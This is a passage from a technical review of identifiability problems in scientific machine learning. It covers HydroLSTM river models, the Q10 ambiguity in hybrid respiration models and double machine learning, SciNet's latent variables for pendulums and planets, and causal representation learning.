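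To narrow the choice, De la Fuente, Bennett and colleagues trained a later version on 569 US catchments together in *A HydroLSTM-Based Machine-Learning Approach to Discovering Regionalized Representations of Catchment Dynamics*. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each catchment's gate weights from 17 attributes, so similar catchments received similar weights. They alternated between short training runs on each catchment and new predictions from the forest until the results were stable.

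The memory cell now behaved in recognizable ways, and similarly in many catchments of the same type. But the model was less accurate, with a median KGE about 0.05 lower than that of one-cell models trained separately and about 0.15 lower than that of an LSTM with 256 cells trained on all the catchments.

At the Colorado river, the cell stayed near zero in winter, while snow accumulated, then rose with the temperature in spring and came close to 1 in summer, so it did not behave like a store of snow. The output gate closed after the melt and cut off the flow. At the Leaf River in Mississippi, where rain dominates, the cell followed the flow and fell below zero in summer, which an amount of stored water cannot do. De la Fuente and colleagues interpret the cell as "potential streamflow", information about how much the river could flow rather than a volume of water. The gate corrects it for current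 conditions, such as whether any snow remains.

This interpretation fits the plots better than calling the cell a store, but the researchers reached it by inspecting the plots, not by changing the cell and observing the result. A search based on correlation could easily have led to a different label, because the Colorado cell is low when there is snow and high when there is none, so it would follow the snow season fairly well with its sign reversed. Its only weather inputs were precipitation and potential evapotranspiration, which the researchers calculated from temperature. The cell may therefore contain little more than a smoothed version of one of its inputs.

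Training the catchments together made the cell more consistent, but partly by averaging the gate weights. A model with a different division between cell and gate, in which the cell accumulates snow and the gate opens when the weather turns warm, could predict the same river's recorded flow equally well.

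## The temperature sensitivity of ecosystem respiration

In the hybrid water models, the network could override the physics because it reset the parameters every day. Ecologists use a simpler hybrid model in which the physical parameter is a single constant. It describes ecosystem respiration, the carbon dioxide released by all the organisms at a site:

R = R_b(x) · Q10^((T − T_ref)/10).

R is respiration, T is air temperature and T_ref is a fixed reference temperature, often 15 °C. Q10 is the factor by which respiration increases when the temperature rises by 10 °C. The base respiration R_b is the rate at the reference temperature. It depends on conditions x, such as season and moisture, but no exact formula for it is known, so a neural network estimates it. Training fits Q10 and the network's weights together to measured respiration. Ecologists then interpret Q10 as the ecosystem's temperature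 sensitivity, which affects forecasts of how much carbon a warmer world will release.

*Linking machine learning and physical-biological dynamic system modelling* (Reichstein, Gans and colleagues, 2020) presented an early version of the model, which separated a physico-chemical response to temperature from a learned biological activity. Reichstein and a larger group developed it in a book chapter, *Combining system modeling and machine learning into hybrid ecosystem modeling* (2022). The same model is now the introductory example in *Getting Started*, the guide to EasyHybrid, a software package for hybrid models.

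### An exact ambiguity

Suppose that the network also receives the temperature as an input. Write f for (T − T_ref)/10. Then for any positive number c,

R_b · Q10^f = (R_b · c^f) · (Q10/c)^f.

The right-hand side has the same form as the original equation, with a different base respiration and Q10. A flexible network can learn the factor c^f, so training can produce any positive Q10 without changing the predicted respiration.

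For example, suppose the true Q10 is 1.5 and the fitted Q10 is 2.0, so c = 0.75. With a true base respiration of 2 units, the two versions compare as follows.

| Temperature | True base × temperature factor | Fitted base × temperature factor | Respiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C below reference | 2.00 × 0.67 | 2.67 × 0.50 | 1.33 |
| At reference | 2.00 × 1.00 | 2.00 × 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 °C above reference | 2.00 × 1.50 | 1.50 × 2.00 | 3.00 |

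The network multiplies the base respiration by 0.75 on the warm day and by 1.33 on the cold one, which exactly cancels the error in Q10. More data of the same kind would not help. In the single-store example, mass balance determined the unknown scale c, but no conservation law applies here. Checking units does not distinguish the two versions either, because both have the right units.

The error matters when someone uses Q10 without the network. With base respiration held fixed, a Q10 of 2.0 implies that 4 °C of warming raises respiration by 32%, while the true value implies 18%. The complete model would still give 18% if the network also received the warmer temperatures and remained accurate at them.

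Removing temperature from the network's inputs solves only part of the problem, because other inputs can predict it. Summer sunshine, for instance, goes with warm air. Split f into a part m(x) that the other inputs predict and a remainder η that they do not, and write θ for the logarithm of Q10. If training arrives at a wrong value θ′, the network can compensate by adding (θ − θ′)m(x) to the logarithm of base respiration. The error that remains in the logarithm of the flux is

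(θ − θ′)η.

Only the part of temperature that the other inputs cannot predict can therefore reveal a wrong Q10. If temperature typically differs from their prediction by 3 °C, η is about 0.3, and confusing a Q10 of 1.5 with one of 2.0 produces errors of about 9% in the flux. If the difference is 0.5 °C, the errors are only 1.4%, which measurement noise would easily hide.

### Experiments at an Austrian flux tower

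If base respiration were known, a single noise-free measurement would determine Q10. A tutorial for EasyHybrid uses a synthetic data set that, judging by its file name, was made for the 2022 chapter. The first row has a base respiration of 1.425, a temperature of 2.1 °C and a respiration of 0.845. Solving the equation with a reference temperature of 15 °C gives Q10 = 1.50. A real tower does not record base respiration, so the model has to separate the two factors.

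*Causal hybrid modeling with double machine learning* (Cohrs, Varando and colleagues, 2024) tested how well it does so, following the 2022 chapter in using data from a tower at Neustift in Austria. Such towers measure the net exchange of carbon dioxide between the land and the air every half hour. At night there is no photosynthesis, so the net exchange equals respiration. After the researchers excluded values that had not been directly measured, 4,331 points from five years remained, about 10% of the night-time record.

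The true Q10 at Neustift is unknown, so the researchers first created synthetic respiration data with a Q10 of 1.5. They used the measured air temperatures, a base respiration that followed the seasonal cycle of sunlight, and random noise with a standard deviation of 20% of the flux. They drew 100 data sets at each of several sample sizes. The network for base respiration had two hidden layers of 16 units.

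When this network received temperature as an input, the average estimate of Q10 was between 2.1 and 2.3 at every sample size. The estimates varied widely, and more data barely reduced the spread. Without temperature as an input, the estimates converged on 1.5 as the amount of data increased.

The failure is more striking because training began close to the true Q10 and moved away from it. Cohrs and colleagues drew the initial Q10 from a normal distribution centred on the true value, with a standard deviation of 0.1. This choice may also make the successful runs without temperature look better than they would in practice, since an analyst with real data would not know where to start.

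Any positive Q10 is mathematically possible, but the estimates covered a limited range. Cohrs and colleagues attribute this to the starting value, the first steps of training and the network's inductive biases. They warn that an analyst could mistake such a range for a valid estimate of uncertainty.

They trained each model on the measured data with 100 random seeds and added vapour pressure deficit, a measure of how dry the air is, to the inputs. The table includes double machine learning, an alternative way to estimate Q10 explained in the part after next.

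| Method | Temperature given to the base-respiration model? | Mean Q10 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | yes | 2.816 |
| Joint training | no | 1.322 |
| Double machine learning, random forests | no | 1.407 |
| Double machine learning, neural networks | no | 1.409 |

(The means in one of the paper's captions differ from these by up to 0.01.) The jointly trained estimates lay between 2.5 and 3.5 with temperature as an input, and between 1 and 2 without it. The choice of inputs changed the estimated Q10 far more than the choice of seed did, so an analyst who retrained only the model with temperature as an input would not have seen a value near 1.4. At fixed base respiration, 4 °C of warming would increase respiration by 51% if Q10 were 2.816, and by 15% if it were 1.407.

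An earlier study of many ecosystems found a Q10 of about 1.41 ± 0.1, which agrees well with the estimate from double machine learning. The agreement is encouraging, but it isn't a test against a known answer. The earlier study also removed the seasonal cycle before estimating the sensitivity, so the two methods could share an error.

### How regularization changes Q10

When data are scarce, modellers often use regularization, which restricts a network during training so that it does not fit noise. One method, dropout, randomly switches off some units at each training step. Another, weight decay, penalizes large weights. According to Cohrs and colleagues, the 2022 chapter had already reported that regularization can bias the physical parameter of a hybrid model.

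In their synthetic tests with a dropout rate of 0.2 and no temperature input, joint training substantially overestimated Q10 in small samples, and the estimate approached 1.5 only slowly as the samples grew. Weight decay had a similar effect. In further tests with dropout rates from 0.05 to 0.3, the bias grew in proportion to the rate.

The overestimate probably arises because regularization restricts the network but not Q10. For example, if summer is 15 °C warmer than winter, base respiration is 1.5 times as high in summer, and the true Q10 is 1.5, then summer respiration is 1.5 × 1.5^1.5, or 2.76, times the winter rate. If regularization were strong enough to keep the network's output constant, the whole difference would be attributed to Q10, and its fitted value would be 2.76^(1/1.5), or 1.97.

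When the network's inputs included temperature, dropout instead improved the estimates of Q10. They moved closer to 1.5 and their spread shrank with more data, because the restricted network could no longer compensate for every change in Q10. Regularization can therefore make a parameter look well determined by favouring one of many equally good solutions. On real data, an analyst could not tell from the fit whether that solution was close to the truth.

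### Double machine learning

Double machine learning, a method from econometrics, estimates the effect of one variable on another while allowing for many other influences. Cohrs and colleagues applied it by first taking logarithms, which turns the respiration equation into a sum:

ln R = ln R_b(x) + θf, where θ = ln Q10.

The procedure then has four steps.

1. Train a model to predict ln R from the other inputs x, without temperature.
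2. Train a second model to predict f, the temperature term, from the same inputs.
3. Subtract each prediction from the observed value, leaving two residuals.
4. Regress the first residual on the second. The slope is θ, and Q10 = e^θ.

Suppose that on one night the season and the other inputs predict a temperature of 10 °C and a respiration of 2.00. The actual temperature is 13 °C, and the tower measures a respiration of 2.26. The temperature residual is 0.3, in units of 10 °C, and the respiration residual is ln(2.26/2.00), about 0.122. Their ratio is 0.407, which corresponds to a Q10 of 1.50. The regression combines thousands of such comparisons, most of them much noisier than this one.

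Analysts should train the models in the first two steps on different data from those used in the regression. Otherwise the models could fit the noise in the regression nights and distort the residuals. To avoid wasting data, analysts split the record into parts and use each part in turn for the regression, training the models on the other parts.

Double machine learning tolerates moderate errors in the first two models because the resulting bias in θ depends, to a good approximation, on products and squares of those errors. Halving both errors therefore cuts the bias to about a quarter. In joint training, an error in base respiration can pass directly into Q10. The greater tolerance of double machine learning explains why dropout hardly affected it in the synthetic tests. Its estimates also converged faster than those from joint training and were less biased in small samples.

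Double machine learning does not remove the exact ambiguity, however. If x included temperature, the second model would predict temperature perfectly and leave no residual for the regression. The estimate of Q10 depends on assuming that base respiration does not respond to temperature once the other inputs are known. Joint training without temperature depends on the same assumption, and it also recovered a Q10 of 1.5 when the sample was large enough.

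After estimating Q10, the researchers hold it fixed and train a new network for base respiration that also takes temperature as an input. This network can learn any temperature response that the constant Q10 leaves out. A forecast of warming should then use the whole model, since Q10 alone may no longer account for the full response.

### When the estimate is causal

The slope measures the effect of temperature on respiration only under assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Cohrs and colleagues present these assumptions in a causal graph, a diagram showing which variables influence others. The most demanding assumption is that x includes every important common cause of temperature and respiration. Season is one such cause, and they represent it with the smoothed cycle of sunlight.

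Rain could also bias the estimate of Q10. At Santa Rita, a dry grassland site in the United States, estimated respiration rose suddenly after a rainfall that followed two months of drought. Rain often cools the air as well. If nothing in x records the wetting of the soil, nights after rain appear in the regression as cool nights with high respiration and lower the estimated Q10. The Neustift analysis included air dryness but not soil moisture.

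Adding an input can change what the estimate measures, or bias it. Warm air can hold more water and dries the soil, which affects respiration. Vapour pressure deficit is therefore a mediator, a variable through which temperature acts. Including it removes that part of the effect, so the Neustift estimate represents the immediate, direct response to temperature, without any effect through drying. Someone forecasting respiration in a warmer and drier climate needs both the direct effect and the effect through drying. Including a mediator can also bias the estimate if the mediator and respiration share an unmeasured cause.

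The equation also assumes that the site has one Q10 for all conditions. *Predicting Ecosystem Respiration Under Climate Extremes Requires Varying Parameters* (2025) reports that fixed parameters calibrated in normal years cannot represent an ecosystem in extreme drought or extreme wetness. If the sensitivity varies, a regression with a constant slope gives an average that weights nights with unusual temperatures most heavily. Double machine learning can let the slope depend on other inputs, but it then needs enough data under each set of conditions.

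Even with a correct graph, the method fails when temperature barely varies on its own. For n independent measurements, the standard error of θ is roughly

σ/(s√n),

where σ is the noise in ln R and s is the standard deviation of the temperature residual. Take 100 measurements with 20% noise. If temperature departs from its predicted value by 3 °C, s is 0.3, and a 95% interval around a Q10 of 1.5 runs from about 1.3 to 1.7. With departures of 0.5 °C, it runs from 0.7 to 3.3, so the data cannot even show whether warming raises or lowers respiration. Matching the first interval would take 36 times as many measurements. Small errors in the two prediction models also do more damage, because the bias they cause is divided by approximately s².

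Adding inputs helps guard against common causes, but each one that predicts temperature also makes s smaller. Successive half-hours are not independent, so the 4,331 points at Neustift contain less information than the same number of independent points would. The synthetic test was easier than the real problem because its noise was independent from one point to the next. Heating a sealed chamber to temperatures chosen by the experimenter would avoid much of the difficulty, because temperature would then vary independently of the season and the weather.

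### A second measured quantity

During the day, a flux tower cannot measure respiration directly because it records only the difference between photosynthesis and respiration (Glauch, Kroker and colleagues, 2026, *A process-informed deep learning biosphere model for ecosystem carbon flux partitioning*). A net uptake of 8 units could be 10 taken up and 2 released, or 14 taken up and 6 released. Cohrs and colleagues describe earlier work that tried to separate the two fluxes by using a separate network for each, with different inputs. In 2022, Zhan and colleagues found that different random starting weights still gave different fluxes, especially in extreme conditions.

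Zhan's team then added a second target, solar-induced chlorophyll fluorescence, a faint glow that leaves emit as they absorb sunlight. The network had to predict fluorescence from its own estimate of photosynthesis, and the spread across random starts shrank. Fluorescence helps because it is related to photosynthesis, one of the two unknown fluxes, rather than to their difference. But the network also has to learn that relationship, and Cohrs and colleagues describe fluorescence and photosynthesis as correlated "under normal conditions". The learned relationship may therefore be least reliable in the extreme conditions where the ambiguity was worst.

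Double machine learning is another way to divide the net flux, and it defines photosynthesis as the causal effect of light on that flux. Cohrs and colleagues compared their version with the earlier neural networks at 36 sites. The median R² between the two methods was 0.94 for the net flux, 0.95 for photosynthesis and 0.63 for respiration. Respiration varies less, which lowers its R², and the two methods' estimates of it typically differed by less in absolute terms than their estimates of photosynthesis. Even so, close agreement on the measured net flux did not ensure close agreement on how respiration changes over time.

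Ahrens, Moon and Alonso (2026), in *Hybrid Flux Partitioning in Julia*, estimated Q10 together with the division of the net flux at hundreds of towers. They report that the values fall in a relatively narrow range across ecosystems. A bias caused by the seasons should differ between sites with different seasonal cycles, so this agreement supports the estimates. The agreement would be weaker evidence if a shared starting value or training procedure kept the estimates close together.

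Evaporation shows more clearly why a second measurement can work. *Hybrid modeling of evapotranspiration* (ElGhawi, Kraft and colleagues, 2023) uses neural networks to predict two resistances that control evaporation, one for the leaf pores and one for the turbulent air above the leaves. Different pairs of resistances can produce the same evaporation. One version of the model uses theory to constrain the air resistance. Another must also predict the heat that the air carries away from the surface, which depends directly on the air resistance but not on the leaf pores. Measuring this heat therefore narrows the range of possible air resistances, and evaporation can then constrain the leaf resistance.

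A second measurement does not help if the model connects it to the first through another free quantity. The global model that Gikalo and colleagues studied uses observations of the water and carbon cycles. It calculates photosynthesis by multiplying transpiration by a water-use efficiency that a network learns. A photosynthesis of 10 units can therefore be 2 units of transpiration at an efficiency of 5, or 4 units at 2.5. This may be one reason the transpiration fraction could vary so widely in their experiment despite the carbon data.

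*A mathematical theory and governed graph architecture* (2026) states this point more generally. It groups parameter values that produce identical observations and proves that taking fewer observations can merge these groups but never split them. Adding a measurement may therefore separate two solutions, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

Researchers can also study the ambiguity in a purely physical model. *Parameter estimation for land-surface models using Neural Physics* (2025) describes one, written with machine-learning software so that training methods can estimate its parameters. The model omits subsurface soil moisture, which makes it easier to study which parameters can be distinguished. The paper measures the remaining equifinality and identifies specific ways to reduce it.

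When no suitable second measurement exists, researchers can at least report how much the solutions differ. Gikalo and colleagues accept a spread as equifinality only if every solution fits as well as ordinary training does. PCGrad, one of the alternative methods they tried, produced a larger spread in the transpiration fraction than their own method (0.621 compared with 0.491), but its worst solutions fitted only as well as the worst ordinary ones, or less well. Part of the extra spread may therefore have come from poorer fits.

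*Biogeochemistry-Informed Neural Network (BINN) for Improving Accuracy of Model Prediction* (2025) uses dropout to estimate the uncertainty in a hybrid model of soil carbon. In a test with synthetic data and 21 unknown parameters, the model did well at recovering those that strongly influence the predictions. Dropout is convenient, but it samples variations of one trained network and could miss distant solutions, as random seeds did in the transpiration experiment. The comparison with an older method, PRODA, is more informative because the two predicted soil carbon about equally well, yet BINN placed more of the incoming carbon in deep soil and estimated slightly lower carbon transfer efficiency.

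## Latent variables of pendulums and other simple mechanical systems

In the respiration model, scientists knew the equation and were uncertain about one constant. Some physicists instead train a neural network on raw measurements of a moving system, without giving it an equation or a list of variables, and hope that it will learn the variables. Pendulums and planets suit such experiments because physicists already know which variables describe them.

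The usual tool is an autoencoder, a network whose encoder turns the input into a few numbers, called latents, and whose decoder learns to rebuild the input from them. Suppose the input is 50 successive positions of a pendulum and there are only two latents. The decoder can rebuild the positions only if the latents contain everything that differs from one pendulum to another. If the pendulums differ only in stiffness and damping, researchers hope that one latent will represent the stiffness and the other the damping.

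The narrow layer limits how many numbers the network can use, but it doesn't determine which quantities they represent, because the decoder can undo any invertible mixing of them. Recovering the physical variables requires another criterion for choosing among the possible mixtures.

### SciNet and the damped pendulum

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) introduced SciNet, a variant of the autoencoder. Its decoder receives a question along with the latents and learns to answer it instead of rebuilding the input. For the pendulum, the input was 50 positions over five seconds, the question was a time within the first ten seconds, and the answer was the position at that time.

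The researchers simulated 95,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples. Every pendulum had the same mass, starting amplitude and phase. The spring constant κ varied between 5 and 10 kg/s², and the damping factor b between 0.5 and 1 kg/s.

SciNet had three latents, one more than it needed. Its encoder gives each latent a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. Training minimizes

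squared error + (β/2) Σ(μ² + σ² − ln σ²),

where the sum runs over the latents and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is smallest when μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every pendulum, in which case the latent carries no information. The network therefore uses a latent only if doing so improves the answers enough. The penalty also discourages correlation between latents.

After training, the typical error was below 2% of the amplitude. One latent varied almost linearly with b and hardly depended on κ. Another varied almost linearly with κ alone, and the third stayed close to zero. The first two latents matched physical variables much more closely than any memory cell in the river networks did.

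The name of the second latent is still uncertain. Iten and colleagues describe it both as the spring constant and as the frequency, ω, which satisfies

ω² = κ/m − b²/(4m²).

With the mass m fixed at 1 kg and weak damping, ω is close to √κ. Between κ = 5 and κ = 10, the square root departs from a straight line by only about 4% of its total change, so the two would look almost alike on a plot. The data also cannot separate the spring constant from the mass, because only κ/m affects the frequency and the mass never changed. Someone who read the latent as κ would expect it to stay the same if a heavier weight hung on the same spring, but the weight would oscillate more slowly, as if the spring were softer.

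The result also depends on how the researchers chose the pendulums. They note that SciNet finds the textbook variables "under the assumption of uncorrelated sampling", and leave correlated variables to later work. If stiff springs had usually come with strong damping, a preference for uncorrelated latents would have favoured mixtures of κ and b over the true pair. Snow and soil water would pose this problem because both follow the seasons.

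### Planetary angles

Iten and colleagues used a different preference for variables that change with time. They gave SciNet the directions of Mars and the Sun as seen from Earth and trained it to predict these directions in later weeks. The network could only update its two latents each week by adding a constant to each, and it learned these constants during training.

The data were random stretches of a simulated record in which both planets moved on circular orbits. The record contained 3,665 weekly observations, spanning about the length of Copernicus's life. SciNet predicted the directions to within 0.4% of a full circle. Its latents were linear combinations of the two planets' angles as seen from the Sun, although the network was given only angles seen from Earth.

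The restriction to adding a constant explains much of this result. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes appears to move backwards, so no constant weekly step can describe its motion. Seen from the Sun, Earth advances by about 6.90 degrees per week and Mars by 3.67, so the sum of their angles also advances steadily, by 10.57 degrees, and the difference by 3.23. The rule therefore favours heliocentric angles, but it does not favour the individual angles of Earth and Mars over combinations of them. The paper's main text correctly describes the latents as storing such combinations, although its summary of the experiment says that they store the two angles themselves.

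Real orbits are slightly elliptical, so a planet's actual direction from the Sun does not advance evenly. Astronomers use an idealized angle, the mean longitude, that does. For Mars, the two can differ by more than 10 degrees. On real data, the same preference for a simple update would therefore favour the mean longitude over the planet's actual direction.

In *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, Li, Gu and Wu (2024) extended SciNet to learn the variables and their equation of motion together. Their examples include Newtonian gravity and quantum mechanics, again with simulated data.

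### Counting variables in a video

In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) started from video, including video of real systems. They first trained a network with a middle layer of 64 or 8,192 numbers to predict the next two frames from the previous two. They then estimated how many independent variables those numbers contained.

The estimate uses distances between neighbouring points. Doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by about four on a surface and sixteen in a four-dimensional space. If the number of neighbours within radius r grows as r^d, d is the number of variables. The table compares the estimates with the known values, using numbers from the appendix by Chen and colleagues.

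| System | Video | True number | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular motion | simulated | 2 | 2.19 |
| Spiral chemical wave | simulated | 2 | 2.16 |
| Single pendulum | simulated | 2 | 2.05 |
| Double pendulum | real | 4 | 4.71 |
| Swing stick (two linked arms) | real | 4 | 4.89 |
| Elastic double pendulum | simulated | 6 | 5.34 |

The researchers rounded each estimate to the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs. This gives the right answer for all six systems. Rounding to the nearest whole number would incorrectly give 5 for each of the last three. Rounding to an even number is sensible for pendulums, but it relies on knowledge of mechanics that a user would not have for an unfamiliar system. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), a follow-up that looks for variables with smooth motion, rounds to the nearest whole number.

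The real double pendulum provided 100 videos, 80 of them for training and validation. Those 80 videos last 11 seconds each at 60 frames per second, so they contain 52,800 frames, but they record only 80 separate releases of the pendulum. The simulated single and elastic pendulums had 1,200 sequences each. The method gave 8 variables for a lava lamp, 8 for an inflatable dancing figure and 24 for a fire, but nobody knows the correct numbers.

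### Variables that resist naming

To obtain the variables themselves, Chen and colleagues trained a second autoencoder whose middle layer had the estimated number of latents. The four standard variables for the double pendulum are the angles and angular velocities of its two arms. According to Columbia Engineering (2022), two of the latents loosely matched the angles. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and combinations of known quantities, but found no good match.

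When the researchers restarted the training, the number of variables stayed the same but the variables themselves changed. Columbia Engineering presents this as a sign that there are alternative ways to describe the universe. A simpler explanation is that each run learned a different invertible function of the same angles and velocities, and most such functions have no name. The number of variables was reproducible because it is the same for all of these functions.

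Chen and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict the standard variables from the latents, using 30% of the data with known answers. For the double pendulum, it estimated the angles to within about 10 degrees and the angular velocities to within about 88 and 127 degrees per second. Predictions from four principal components of the larger middle layers were considerably worse. Like the soil-moisture probes, this test shows only that the latents contain information about the angles and velocities.

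Even choosing alternative state variables by hand takes care. Kinetic and potential energy do not fully determine the state of a single pendulum, although Chen and colleagues suggest that they could replace its angle and velocity. Both energies are the same whether the arm is on the left or the right, and whether it is rising or falling.

### Why independence is not enough

SciNet's pendulum experiment combined a narrow layer with a preference for independent latents. If independent signals combine linearly and at most one is Gaussian, independent component analysis can recover them, up to their order and scale. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence is generally not enough to recover signals from nonlinear mixtures.

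Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for any two or more independent latents with a probability density, infinitely many invertible functions mix all of them together and leave their joint distribution unchanged. The observations alone therefore cannot determine whether a network, such as an autoencoder, has learned the original latents or mixed ones.

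The simplest example uses two independent standard normal variables, z₁ and z₂. Their joint density depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the origin. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves that distance unchanged, so

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

are also independent standard normal variables, although each depends on both originals. For other distributions, one can convert each variable to a normal one by matching percentiles, rotate, and convert back.

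If κ and b are spread evenly over SciNet's ranges, a pendulum with κ = 9.21 and b = 0.75 lies at the 84th and 50th percentiles, which correspond to 1 and 0 on the normal scale. The rotation gives 0.71 for both, which is the 76th percentile, so the new values are κ′ = 8.80 and b′ = 0.88. Over many pendulums, κ′ and b′ are independent and evenly spread, just as κ and b are. A decoder that first reverses these steps makes the same predictions.

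SciNet's success must therefore depend on something besides independence. One likely reason is that the encoder adds separate noise to each latent, which favours latents with separate effects on the answer. Stiffness mainly changes the timing of the swings, and damping mainly changes their height. If a system's variables had overlapping effects, the same training might well produce latents that mix them.

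### Twelve thousand trained models

The theorem leaves open whether such preferences usually lead to the right variables in practice. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known underlying factors, such as an object's shape and position. They compared six methods, each with six regularization strengths and 50 random seeds per strength, and scored how well each model separated the factors.

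The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, on average. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the remaining 41%, enough that a run with poor settings often outscored one with good settings.

No measure that a user could calculate without knowing the factors reliably identified the good runs. The researchers also tried applying settings that had worked on one data set to another. When both the data set and the scoring method changed, these settings did at least as well as a random choice only 54.9% of the time. A scientist looking for unknown variables has the same problem, because telling which run to trust would require already knowing the variables.

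The researchers found that models that separated the factors better did not reliably help a later model learn from fewer examples, a benefit that could have made them useful when data are scarce. They tested this by comparing the later model's accuracy after 100 labelled examples with its accuracy after 10,000.

### What makes recovery possible

A rotation can hide in one set of conditions and show up in another. Suppose z₁ and z₂ have equal variances in summer, so that the 45-degree mixtures u and v are uncorrelated. In winter, the variances are 4 and 1. The correlation between u and v is then

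(4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6.

If the analyst knows the season of each observation and requires the latents to be independent within each season, this rotation is no longer possible. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) generalizes the idea by replacing the season with an auxiliary variable, which can be the time, the history of the series or other available information. A network learns to distinguish real pairs of observation and auxiliary variable from pairs in which the auxiliary variable has a random value.

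Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved a similar result for autoencoders with noisy observations. In the simplest case, the true latents z* and the learned latents z satisfy

T*(z*) = A T(z),

where T* and T apply a separate function to each latent and A is an invertible matrix. If the auxiliary variable changes only the averages of the latents, A can still mix them. If it also changes their spread in sufficiently varied ways, A can often do no more than reorder them. Each latent then matches one true variable, but perhaps on a stretched or reversed scale. The theorem does not supply a name or a unit.

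The latents must also be independent of each other once the auxiliary variable is known, an assumption that would be hard to defend for a river. Snow and soil water in January both depend on that winter's precipitation, so knowing the month does not make them independent. Using the history of the series instead of the month would help only if that history accounted for all the dependence between them.

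Causal representation learning drops the requirement that latents be independent and looks for causal variables that may influence one another. To identify them, it relies on interventions, multiple views of the same system, or multiple environments in which the same mechanism operates but its variables have different distributions. An experimenter can create such environments by changing one setting at a time.

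Duffy, Fredriksson and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised learning of physical concepts via causal representation learning*, give a theorem for this kind of experiment. To recover r latents, it needs r + 2 environments that favour different values of the latents and differ in how tightly they restrict them. The researchers compare how probable an observation is in two environments. The unknown measurement process and the background distribution cancel, leaving

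log(p₁/p_e) = Σ(½M_i c_i² − B_i c_i) + constant,

where c_i is a latent and M_i and B_i describe how the two environments differ. Each latent contributes its own quadratic curve. Mixing two latents by a 45-degree rotation would add a term in their product unless their M values were equal, and the equation has no such term. To cover nonlinear mixtures too, the full proof compares the points at which weighted sums of these ratios are flat.

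| Information besides the observations | What can remain unknown about the latents |
|---|---|
| None, even if the latents are independent | Any of infinitely many mixtures |
| An auxiliary variable that changes only their averages | A linear mixture, after a separate function of each |
| An auxiliary variable that also changes their spread | Their order and a separate function of each |
| r + 2 sufficiently different environments of the kind Duffy's theorem requires | Their order, scale and zero point |

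### Causal latents in simulated physics

Duffy and colleagues tested their method on a damped oscillator, with 5,000 simulated trajectories in each of four environments. One was a general background distribution, and the other three concentrated on (κ, b) values of (1, 1), (3.5, 1) and (1, 3.5). The mean correlation between each true variable and its matching latent was 0.895 in the three selected environments and 0.708 in the background one.

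The lower score is more informative because the selected environments are tight clusters, with standard deviations of 0.1 for κ and 0.2 for b. If the score pools all three environments, a latent that only distinguished the stiff cluster from the others would correlate with κ at more than 0.99, even if it didn't measure stiffness within any cluster. In the background environment, a correlation of 0.708 means that the latent explains about half the variance.

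The researchers also added noise to the latents and used another network to reconstruct the motion. Adding noise to either latent raised the error about 28-fold, which shows that both carried useful information. The error could also rise this way if each latent combined more than one parameter, so this test does not show that each one represents a single parameter.

A simulated collision between a ball and a rotating rod gave scores of 0.810 and 0.746, which varied widely between runs. Several models of magnets and a quantum system scored between 0.88 and 0.99, but each had only one latent, so there was no other latent for it to mix with. In the quantum case, the latent also worked for larger systems than those in training, which is good evidence that it did not depend on the system's size.

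These experiments meet the theorem's conditions only approximately. For example, the theorem assumes that each latent can take any real value, whereas a spring constant is positive.

### A real experiment with known causes

These methods can fail on real measurements even when an experimenter controls every cause. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used a small tunnel containing a lamp, two rotating polarizing filters, light sensors and a camera. They controlled the lamp's red, green and blue brightness and the angles of the two filters, so they knew all five causes.

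The researchers first tested a method that compares environments, using 60,000 images from six environments. Its mean correlation with the true causes was 0.285 on these real images and 0.891 on images from a noise-free simulator of the same tunnel. The researchers conclude that the method is highly sensitive to measurement noise. Its five runs on the real images also produced very different causal graphs.

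The second method compared different views of the tunnel, such as images and sensor readings. It recovered the lamp's colours but not the filter angles, even though one of the views was an almost direct measurement of each angle. The third, which uses sequences over time and information about which cause changed, failed on both real and simulated data. The average R² between its latents and their intended causes was 0.092 on real data and 0.120 on simulated data.

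An ordinary network trained with the correct answers recovered all five causes from new images, so the images did contain the missing information. The filter angles are hard to separate without those answers because the brightness depends on the angle between the filters, and their individual positions show up only in reflections from the frames.

Gamella and colleagues point out that failure on such a simple system is more informative than success, which would not guarantee that a method works elsewhere. They also chose the causal relations between the inputs, so they tested the methods' assumptions about measurement but not those about natural causes.

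Other recent work has not closed this gap. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.96 with the true latents on synthetic data, compared with 0.23 to 0.37 for Khemakhem and colleagues' method. On real data, it tests only whether the latents help with forecasting. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) uses controlled data because the true causes are hard to obtain for real data sets. According to *From Observation to Insight* (2026), extending the theoretical guarantees to open-ended scientific problems "remains elusive".

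### Guarantees for finite data

Most of these theorems assume unlimited data. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which applies causal representation learning to social surveys, notes that much less work deals with inference from finite real data. In the theorems, a model matches the observed distributions exactly, but with a finite sample, several models can match them to within sampling error.

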